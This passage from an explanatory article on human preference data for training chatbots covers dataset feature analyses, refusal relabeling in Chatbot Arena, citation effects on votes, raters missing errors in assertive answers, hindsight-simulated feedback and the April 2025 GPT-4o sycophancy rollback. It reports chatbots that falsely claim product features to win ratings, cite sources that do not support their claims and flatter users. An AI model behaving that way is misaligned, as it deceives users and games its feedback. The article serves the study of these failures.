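| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% | 35% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% | 60% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 | 9% | 43% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% | 43% |
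| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% | 43% |
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging | +44 | 23% | 72% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% | 43% |
| Community Alignment | Answers with concrete, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% | 68% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% | 33% |
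| Community Alignment | Uses narrative prose, not lists | −48 | 16% | 26% |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% | 66% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% | 54% |

Raters favour direct answers in every dataset and structured formatting in most. Most other effects are specific to one dataset. PRISM's raters disliked it when a model declined to take any position on a contentious topic, but they also marked down definitive opinions (−8 points) and favoured a neutral tone (+9).

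These effects are correlations from regressions that control only for length, but a reward model can still learn from them. In HH-RLHF, responses that express uncertainty tend to lose, and raters may just have wanted an answer when one was available. A reward model could instead learn that admitting doubt is bad. Movva and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on HH-RLHF made models overconfident.

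Some feature descriptions are hard to reconcile. On Reddit, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" has an effect of +29 points, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" has an effect of −10. The autoencoder presumably separated two different kinds of answer, but the descriptions don't capture the difference.

### Refusals in the Arena

The refusal feature has the largest effect in the Arena data. The team read the pairs with the highest values for this feature. In these pairs, one response declined a toxic request and the other often complied, and voters almost always chose the latter. Voters also disfavoured responses that avoided sexual content, and this effect remained after the team controlled for refusals and after they removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

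"Unsafe" covers a wide range here. The four examples the paper prints are all requests for fiction. In one, the user wants an interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who rubs her bloated belly and remembers her fellow passengers as "juicy". One model wrote the scene, and the other declined because of the implied harmful acts. A user who wants a dark joke about cannibalism has an obvious reason to prefer the model that wrote it. Another example is a sexual story that most developers would want a model to refuse. Votes in both cases count equally towards the −31 points.

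The feature is also broader than its name. It is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model that looked for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8% of all pairs. By that count, at least 45% of the pairs behind the −31 points contain no explicit refusal. They may contain partial refusals, lectures or evasive answers, which voters could dislike for other reasons.

### Why did responses about sustainability lose?

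In Community Alignment, a response that emphasizes sustainability wins only about a third of the time. Hostility to environmentalism is a doubtful explanation, since 75% of the raters describe themselves as politically center or left-leaning, and the response pairs suggest a different one.

One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning response recommended a classic black tuxedo, while the losing one said that sustainability should come first and suggested renting or buying second-hand. For a beginner who wanted to build a website, advice on defining the site's purpose beat advice on finding a web host that runs on renewable energy. Both losing responses changed the subject, and Movva and colleagues conclude that such responses seem to lose because they are irrelevant.

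This probably happened so often because the dataset's makers prompted the model for diverse values, so it had to bring in some value whether or not the question called for one. If raters dislike such detours in general, other themes should lose as well, and many do. Cultural or spiritual reflections have an effect of −25 points, and a focus on luxury −10. Raters also favoured responses that did *not* emphasize community ties (+20), technology (+19) or economics (+14). It is more plausible that raters wanted an answer to their question than that they objected to community, technology, luxury and the environment.

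The size of the effect varies significantly with raters' politics and country, so irrelevance may not be the whole explanation. Some raters may dislike the theme itself, or an off-topic remark may annoy people more when they disagree with it.

An analyst could separate these possibilities by letting the effect depend on the prompt. Let $q$ be 1 if the user asked about something with a clear environmental side, such as heating a house, and 0 otherwise. Then fit

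$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \kappa\, q z + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $z$ is the sustainability feature. The weight is $\beta$ on unrelated prompts and $\beta + \kappa$ on related ones. If raters object only to irrelevance, $\beta$ should be negative and $\beta + \kappa$ should be around zero or above. The regression that produced the −34 points has no such term, so it averages over all prompts.

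The same ambiguity affects a reward model. Its input includes the prompt, so it could learn that raters dislike mentions of sustainability only when the topic is irrelevant to the prompt. But if the topic is relevant to few prompts in the dataset, a reward model that penalizes every mention of the environment will fit the labels about equally well. That model would mark down a good answer about home insulation for mentioning emissions.

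### When datasets disagree

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features don't correspond across datasets. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues chose 12 fairly general features and had GPT-5-mini judge, for 10,000 pairs per dataset, which response showed more of each feature. Several features help a response win in one dataset but hurt its chances in another. The last row of the table comes from the datasets' separate feature lists instead.

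| Feature | Tends to win in | Tends to lose in |
|---|---|---|
| A flippant joke instead of substantive advice | Reddit, Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF |
| An informal, expressive tone | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit | Community Alignment |
| Refusing or deflecting an unethical request | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena |

The team picked the 12 features because they looked interesting, so the table doesn't show how common such reversals are. It also doesn't show that the groups of raters hold opposite values. Arena voters write their own requests and may want to see them fulfilled, whereas raters in half of the HH-RLHF project were asked to identify harmful responses. The features may also differ between datasets, since a joke that a Reddit user wrote for other Reddit users is probably funnier than one from an early Anthropic model.

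Developers often train on several datasets at once, and conflicting labels can then cancel out. The refusing response wins about 35% of the time in the Arena, while refusing a violent or illegal request wins about 57% of the time in HH-RLHF. If a developer mixed equal numbers of such pairs and the reward model treated refusals alike in both, it would predict a win rate of about 46%, which is close to indifference and matches neither dataset. A reward model might avoid this by learning to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but its behaviour on a new prompt would then depend on which dataset the prompt resembled.

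### Changing labels and fitting individual raters

Every feature has a value for every pair, so developers can find the labels behind an effect and change them. Movva and colleagues did this with the Arena refusals. They ranked pairs by the refusal feature, swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the top-ranked pairs, and trained a reward model on the relabeled data. They then tested the model on RewardBench 2, where random guessing gets 25% of the safety items right.

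With the original labels, the reward model got 8.9% on the safety items, so far below chance that it must have learned to rate unsafe responses higher than safe ones. After 1,000 swaps it got 46.2%, and its accuracy on the other parts of the test, including maths and instruction-following, did not change significantly.

Because this is an experiment rather than a correlation, it gives good evidence that these particular labels affected the reward model's judgments about safety. It gives no new evidence about why voters chose as they did. The swapped labels also no longer record anyone's preference. The developer has overruled the voters, which may be right, but it is a decision about what the model should do rather than a correction of faulty data.

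The same swaps change the Arena's ranking. The team recomputed the models' scores on the Elo scale, where a 112-point lead means winning about 66% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Part of the gap between models in the original ranking therefore reflects how often they refuse.

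The second use concerns differences in taste. Many raters in Community Alignment judged enough conversations for the team to estimate a separate weight for each of them. Rater $a$'s weight on feature $j$ comes from a normal distribution,

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2),$$

where $\beta_j$ is the average weight and $\tau_j$ measures how much raters differ. Prose instead of lists divides raters most. Its average weight is −0.37 and its $\tau_j$ is 0.42, while no other feature has a $\tau_j$ above 0.22. A normal distribution with that mean and spread is above zero for almost a fifth of raters, and the paper's own estimate is that 18% prefer paragraphs to lists. The figure depends on the assumed bell shape and includes raters whose preference is very slight. For sustainability, the equivalent calculation with an average of −0.28 and a $\tau_j$ of 0.22 gives about 10%.

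The team adjusted only the weight on prose for each rater. They started from the average weight and updated it using up to 16 of the rater's conversations, which improved the AUC on that rater's other conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but the method lets a developer adapt formatting to each user without adapting political content. Adapting political content could put people in an echo chamber.

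### Asking a language model for the reasons

A simpler approach is to show a language model the two responses and the winner, and ask why that one won. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to reverse constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of labelling by written principles. It starts from the choices and looks for a short list of principles, a constitution, that lets a language model reproduce those choices.

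1. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An algorithm groups similar principles, using their embeddings.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. The language model applies every remaining principle to the pairs, and says whether it favours the first response, favours the second or isn't relevant.
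5. The method discards principles that are wrong more often than right, or relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions.

When Findeis and colleagues left out the testing in the last two steps, performance fell on every dataset and was no better than chance on labels that contradicted the model's own preferences.

Language models tend to agree with human labels even without a constitution, so it is hard to tell whether a constitution has captured the raters' preferences. The team therefore reversed all the labels in a set of human comparisons from AlpacaEval. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution it had derived from 65 of the reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of a new set. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so a low score may mean that the model couldn't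 follow the principles rather than that the principles were wrong.

The team also searched for biases by generating 400 principles from Arena and PRISM pairs, picking out suspicious ones by hand, and testing those on about 13,000 labels. The table shows how often raters chose the response that a principle favoured.

| "Select the response that…" | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
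| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52.2% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| provides a numbered list format | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50.0% (about 14 pairs) | 40.8% | 58.0% |

The results for neutrality agree with the finding that PRISM's raters like a neutral tone, and add another reversal between datasets. In the first row, GPT-4o-mini marked the principle as relevant to 97% of pairs in the Arena and in PRISM. Far fewer pairs probably contain an overly long response, so the model probably just picked the longer one. If so, the result is evidence that longer responses tend to win, but not that voters prefer excessive length.

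Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten features from each method per dataset. With length controlled, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 features predicted labels significantly, compared with 28 from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. When all of a dataset's features were included in one regression, the counts were 34 and 21. The principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI* tended to be general, such as addressing the request "with creativity and clarity", and missed both the Arena's refusals and the sustainability effect. However, Movva and colleagues developed the autoencoder method, and the principles did better on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, where 8 were significant in the joint regression compared with 4 of the autoencoder's features. A language model that reads whole responses can also propose accuracy as a reason, which the embeddings would probably miss.

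In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) also report mostly respectable, general reasons for raters' choices. They asked GPT-4o to explain 18,319 Arena choices and grouped its answers into 21 categories, which cover over 89% of the distinct preferences it had named. Clarity came up in 48% of choices, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. Fifty people then read some of the response pairs and selected possible reasons for the original voter's choice from a list. Their selections included GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time.

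Those 50 people were explaining someone else's vote, so the test shows only that the reasons are plausible. GPT-4o already knew which response had won, and a winning response usually has something clear or thorough about it. A voter who liked the bullet points would look the same as one who valued clarity. The 89% is also a share of the reasons GPT-4o gave, so it doesn't measure how well the categories predict choices.

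### Choosing features by rebuilding the text

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, also use a language model to propose features, but they select among them without any labels. GPT-4o compares each text with five others and lists what sets it apart, which might be that it asks a follow-up question. The method then removes duplicates and rare features. A second model predicts each text word by word, given a list of the features that text has. The method builds the feature set one feature at a time, each time adding the one that most improves these predictions.

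The team tested whether such features also predict preferences. They derived 50 features from 1,000 winning responses in HH-RLHF and 50 from the Reddit data. They then had GPT-4 rate responses on each feature from 1 to 10 and fitted a simple preference model to the ratings. They compared these features with 14 that experts had written for an earlier study.

| Features | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on Reddit |
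|---|---|---|
| 14 from experts | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| Top 5 found automatically | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Top 14 found automatically | 65.5% | 65.8% |
| Top 50 found automatically | 68.1% | 67.9% |

The automatic features come close to the experts' on HH-RLHF and do slightly better on Reddit, but only when more of them are used. This is unsurprising, because the method selects features that make a response's words easier to predict. Topic helps a lot with that, but two responses to the same prompt usually share a topic, and a shared topic can't explain why raters preferred one. The autoencoder avoids this problem by starting from the difference between the two responses.

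### Whose words describe the features?

All of these methods use a language model to put the features into words, so the model's tendencies can affect the result. The effect is greatest when the model is told which response the rater preferred and asked to explain the choice, as in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, the model writes its descriptions without access to the preference labels, so it can't tailor them to the preferred response. It can still give a real difference a misleading name.

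The instructions to GPT-5 in that study may have influenced how it described some features. They include three sample descriptions, including one about not discussing sustainability or the environment and another that reads "fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing". These two are close to the paper's most striking findings, and the second appears word for word among the features for PKU-SafeRLHF. Both patterns are very likely real, given the examples the paper prints. But when a feature mixes refusals with other evasive answers, a sample about refusals could lead GPT-5 to describe them all as refusals. GPT-5-mini then checked the description, but may have interpreted it just as broadly because the two models are from the same family. People could test for this by applying the descriptions to a few hundred pairs themselves.

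Language models' preferences differ from those of human raters. Wedgwood and colleagues had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs from Community Alignment, the Arena and PRISM. The models agreed with the human labels about 70% of the time. The effect on win rate of fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing it was about six points lower for Claude and GPT-5.1 than for people. All three models preferred responses about concrete structures and measurable processes to ones in favour of flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended towards the latter.

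The gap was much wider on Reddit posts asking for legal or academic advice, where GPT-5.1 agreed with the readers' votes only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. On academic questions it favoured longer and more formal answers than the readers did. On legal questions it strongly disfavoured answers that pointed to outside resources, though readers rated those answers highly. When a model's preferences are so consistently opposed to the raters', its explanation of their choices needs testing against their labels before anyone relies on it.

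## Do raters reward good responses, or responses that seem good at the time?

A rater comparing two answers about storing cooked rice can easily see which is longer or friendlier. But the rater has to look up the facts to learn which is correct, and someone has to follow the advice to learn which is more useful. Raters often do neither, so their labels can favour a response that seems accurate but is wrong, or one that pleases the reader but leads to a bad result. Fact-checking during rating would catch a wrong storage time, but it can't show whether someone who follows shopping advice will regret the purchase a month later.

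### Confident responses and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared what raters like with the errors in the responses. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers checked each response for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and needless refusals. A different group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

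The team then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors lowered it much less, as did inconsistency, which means misrepresenting information in the request. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, got no weight, but this result means little because the team used Lasso, a regression that shrinks weights towards zero and shrinks those on rare errors most. With the team's settings, an error found in 1% of responses would probably have to lower the score by about one point to get any weight. Shrinkage can't explain why refusals outweighed factual errors, though, because refusals were rarer.

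The low weight on factual errors might mean that the scorers didn't care about them, didn't notice them, or disagreed with the other group about which responses had them. Crowdworkers agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They also tended to mark any bad response as false. When the team showed them a response written for a different request, they correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though changing the request can't cause either problem.

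In a second experiment, the team used hidden instructions to change the style of the responses. They told the model to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. In another pair of instructions, they asked for a child's vocabulary or an expert's. They collected 1,500 responses from five models, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 of them for each kind of error to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes refusals.

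| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

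Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive responses, even though the researchers found twice as many errors in those as in cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did in assertive responses, more than half as often in cautious responses, and about a fifth as often in responses generated with no style instruction. Complex language did not affect their judgments of fact in this way.

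The crowdworkers' reports are the stronger part of this evidence. The researchers' percentages correspond to about 14 wrong responses out of 57 assertive ones and 6 out of 48 cautious ones, so the difference in the error rates they found could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. The instructions changed the content of responses as well as their tone. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model under the cautious instruction responded that it knew little about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer opportunities for mistakes.

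Responses perceived as more assertive also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. The raters in HH-RLHF may have had a similar preference, since they tended to reject responses that expressed uncertainty. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality score. They treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

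Raters who care about accuracy can still prefer a wrong response if they miss its error. Suppose one response is accurate and the other is wrong but more confident. The confident tone adds half a point to the wrong response's score, and the error subtracts 2 points if the rater notices it. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who notices the error picks the accurate response 82% of the time, and one who misses it picks the accurate response 38% of the time.

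| Share of raters who notice the error | How often the accurate response wins |
|---|---|
| 10% | 42% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 82% |

If only one rater in ten notices the error, a reward model trained on these labels will score the confident but wrong response about 0.3 points higher than the accurate one. The accurate response scores higher once about 28% of raters notice, so even a modest improvement in checking could change what the reward model learns.

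### Citations that don't support the claim

Many chatbots now search the web and cite their sources. Citations should make a response easier to check, but they also make it look well researched, even if nobody opens them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined how citations affect votes. Search Arena was a section of the Chatbot Arena site where two anonymous models with web access answered the same question. It collected about 12,000 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025.

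The team added citation counts to the Arena's usual regression. Their weight was 0.209, so a response with one standard deviation more citations would beat an otherwise evenly matched response about 55% of the time. The counts include citations whether or not the source supports the claim.

To separate the two, the team took about 800 conversations and downloaded the pages that the responses cited. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each response into claims with their citations, then classified each cited page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A second regression used the number of citations of each type.

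| Type of citation | Weight | Win rate in an even contest with one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |
| Contradicts the claim | Not significant | – |

Irrelevant citations predicted votes almost as well as supporting ones. When the team read some of the irrelevant cases, they found models inventing connections, citing loosely related pages, or drawing conclusions that differed subtly from the source. A voter would have to read the cited page to notice any of these problems.

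Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users. That is plausible, but the analysis is correlational, as they point out. Longer responses contain more claims and therefore more citations of every type, and length had an even larger weight of 0.334 on the site. As the paper describes it, the regression on citation types didn't control for length. Responses with more citations may also have been more thorough in ways that voters could see. Some "irrelevant" pages may have supported the claim in a passage that the download missed.

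The result for contradicting citations is harder to interpret. Voters may sometimes have noticed the contradiction, which would offset the appeal of an additional citation, or there may have been too few cases to measure an effect.

Voters did respond to which sources a response cited. With the number of citations held fixed, links to technology sites, community blogs and social media were associated with winning, and links to Wikipedia with losing. In the losing responses that the team read, the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date. When one user asked for sports news, the winning response cited the sports pages of a news outlet. So some voters either looked at the sources or noticed that the answer was out of date.

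### Raters with the knowledge or time to check

*SciArena* (2025) describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Its first 20,832 votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The platform gave both models the same retrieved passages and stripped most of the formatting from their responses. The paper repeats the citation analysis, with one category for citations that are irrelevant or contradict the claim.

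| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Visitors to a public website | Trained researchers |
| Weight on number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Weight on supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Weight on irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting citations) |

The researchers preferred responses whose citations supported the text over those whose citations didn't. They could open the sources, and they often knew the field well enough to recognize a misplaced reference. Their votes were fairly consistent. Two experts with similar backgrounds agreed 82% of the time, and experts repeated their own verdicts 94% of the time after at least two weeks. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* test, by comparison, ordinary users repeated only 68% of their choices after three days.

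Expertise is a likely reason for the difference in citation weights, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The two sites also had different questions, models and formatting, and used different language models to judge the citations. Retrieval could matter too, because a response with more citations on Search Arena may have come from a better search, whereas both models in SciArena started with the same retrieved passages.

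The estimate also depends on what else is in the regression. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes, controlling for length, for content that only one response contained, and for how evenly the citations were spread over different sources. With these controls, a response with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with more diverse sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. These results are compatible with the small positive weight in the original paper, because if the diversity of sources stays the same, many of the extra citations must be repeat references to sources already cited, which clutter the text without adding evidence.

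Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a much smaller set of 169 comparisons by 31 annotators with doctoral-level training. These raters were significantly less likely to choose responses whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list. Raters can see such a mismatch without reading any source, so the finding is evidence that experts look at the citations, but not that they check the claims.

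*OmniScientist* (2025) reports that when raters compared literature reviews, the one with more citations consistently got more votes, even when the other engaged more closely with fewer papers. It describes this as a bias towards apparent comprehensiveness. But coverage is part of what makes a literature review good, and the losing review in one of its examples cited only five papers. The number of citations is a better sign of quality in a literature review than in an answer to a narrow question.

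Expertise can also help when there is no fact to look up. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowdworkers rated replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations with replies that experts judged dismissive, at least one crowdworker read the reply as validating or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. The 48% overstates how often a typical crowdworker was wrong, since one dissenter is enough to count. Still, a reply such as "we all wish things were different" can sound sympathetic while brushing the speaker off, and the experts were better at recognizing this.

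Experts can still reward presentation when they label responses, as the clinicians' choices in the study by Elhassan and colleagues suggested. Someone who can spot an error may prefer a clearer answer that contains one, or may judge accuracy carefully only when asked about it.

Access to sources doesn't help much if raters lack the time to use them. Hosking and colleagues told the crowdworkers who marked errors to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. The researchers paid £0.60 per pair of responses, and median pay was just over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took about three minutes. In that time, a rater had to read the request and both responses and check each response for several kinds of error. Despite the instruction to check facts, crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did.

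Asking raters to mark errors before they choose may help. People who did this gave overall scores that matched the marked errors more closely than scores from people who hadn't looked for errors. Hosking and colleagues call this priming and treat it as a bias, but a developer who wants accuracy to count might welcome it. However, the same people supplied the error marks and the scores, so the closer match may have arisen because both reflected one overall impression. These studies don't test how randomly assigning raters more time or better access to sources would affect preference labels.

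### Satisfaction before and after the outcome

Even a rater who checks every fact has to guess what will happen when someone acts on a response. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this guess gives a language model an incentive to mislead. In simplified form, a rater who judges a response $y$ on reading it reports

$$V_{\text{now}} = \sum_o P_{\text{rater}}(o \mid y)\,u(o),$$

where $o$ is a possible outcome, $u(o)$ is how good it would be for the user, and $P_{\text{rater}}$ is the rater's belief about how likely it is. The response can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by helping the user to act well. It can also raise it just by making the rater too optimistic.

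Hindsight feedback removes much of this second route. The user acts on the response, an outcome follows, and the rater judges the response knowing what happened. The average value of that judgment is

$$V_{\text{later}} = \sum_o P_{\text{world}}(o \mid a)\,u(o),$$

where $a$ is the action that the user took. The response can still affect the result by changing the action, but false claims no longer make the outcome look better than it is. Because waiting for real outcomes is slow and sometimes dangerous, Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate them. Their name for the method, RLHS, stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

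The main example is an online shop. A customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution and has to ask a chatbot about the three models on offer, because only the chatbot can see the product details.

| Television | Price | Resolution in the product details |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

A chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that B had 8K resolution and recommended it as the cheapest option, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C. A rater comparing the two conversations before any purchase has good reason to prefer the first, because B appears to offer the same feature as C for $428 less. The rater no longer has that reason after learning that B doesn't meet the customer's requirement.

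The team scored the true value of each purchase. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. If B lacks 8K resolution, it scores −1.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama chatbots on 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. Another language model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, played the customer and chose between the conversations. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Satisfaction and true value are both on a scale from −1 to 1.

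| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct preference optimization | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned almost perfect satisfaction ratings while steering most of its customers into bad purchases. Results for restaurant recommendations and course advice followed the same pattern. Training only on shopping conversations also affected performance on other tasks. On one set of hallucination tests, average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

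These results show that the incentive can produce a misleading chatbot when nothing else counteracts it. They don't show that human labels would produce an equally misleading one, because the training labels came from simulated customers. The shop also makes deception unusually easy, since customers can't see the product details and don't learn the truth before giving immediate feedback.

### The experiment with 200 shoppers

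Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 participants recruited online, using ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

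| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same before learning the outcome, but more than a full point apart afterwards. The immediate ratings barely indicated which chatbot had given better advice, and for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, they didn't correlate significantly with the true value of the purchase.

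This is good evidence that real people can be satisfied with misleading advice until they see the result. But it comes from only ten scenarios with prewritten replies, and the statistical tests treat the 200 participants as independent even though 20 of them shared each scenario. Participants also weren't spending their own money on something they wanted, and a person about to spend $1,010 on a television might look it up first.

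A further study tested whether the simulated customer chose as people would. Thirty people compared two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the language model every time. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true match rate could be as low as about 70%. The majority preference also doesn't show how many participants disagreed.

### How accurate does the simulation have to be?

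Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight can work even with an imperfect simulator, as long as the simulator doesn't base its view of the world on the chatbot's claims. The chatbot then gains nothing by making those claims more persuasive. To test this, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the 7-billion-parameter model they were training. With reinforcement learning, the true value fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

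A simple calculation shows why random errors do limited damage. Suppose honest advice leads to a purchase worth 1 and false advice to one worth −1, and the simulator reports the wrong outcome with probability $e$ in either case. The average simulated values are

$$\text{honest: } 1-2e, \qquad \text{false: } -(1-2e).$$

With $e = 0.2$, they are 0.6 and −0.6. Honest advice still scores higher, as it does at any error rate below one half. The gap shrinks as the simulator gets worse, so training needs more examples.

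Systematic errors are more serious. If the simulator wrongly treats every television with an unspecified resolution as 8K, it will predict that customers who buy B are happy. Training will then reward the chatbot for recommending B, and the chatbot will learn to repeat the error. The risk is highest when the simulator and the chatbot are the same model, because they probably make the same errors. Simulating outcomes independently of the chatbot's claims removes an incentive to deceive the rater, but the simulated outcomes can still be wrong.

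The shop is an easy test for the simulator, which only has to work out whether a product has a listed feature. For advice on back pain or a career change, it would have to predict how a body or an employer will respond, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex situations may need other forms of simulation. Their result for the smaller simulator therefore can't show how well the method would work on such questions.

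Hindsight also has to extend far enough into the future. The paper proves that stopping after $N$ steps changes the estimated difference between two chatbots by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is how much each further step counts and $\bar r - \underline r$ is the range of possible rewards per step. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the whole future is worth at most 10. Ten steps of hindsight leave a possible error of about 3.1, and 50 steps leave about 0.05. A television purchase reveals most of its value at once, while a decision to leave a job may take years to judge.

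Raters can also see an accurate outcome without learning about the alternatives. In one of the paper's failure cases, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight says that only the $950 one does. The customer buys it and finds that the racks are adjustable, which doesn't reveal that the cheaper model has them too. The team calls seeing only this outcome partial hindsight, and it also tested a version in which the rater sees the full information. That is possible in a simulated shop, but people rarely find out what would have happened if they had taken other advice.

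### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began rolling the update back. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

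One of the changes in the update was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These clicks differ from pairwise labels. A user who clicks thumbs-up judges one response without seeing an alternative. In the style of the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a thumbs-up might be

$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) + b\big),$$

where $b$ covers everything else about the moment, such as the user's mood or how pleasant the topic is. When one person compares two responses, $b$ affects both and cancels out. With thumbs it doesn't, so a response can get credit for a good mood that it had nothing to do with. Most developers also can't choose who clicks, and people who press a button may differ from those who don't.

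OpenAI was careful about how much it blamed the thumbs data.

| Part of the process | What OpenAI said about it |
|---|---|
| Thumbs data | Can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, and likely amplified the shift |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Made the effects worse in some cases, with no evidence of a broad increase |
| Primary reward signal | Had held sycophancy in check until the combined changes weakened its influence |
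| Side-by-side comparisons | One of several measures used to test updates with a small number of users before release |

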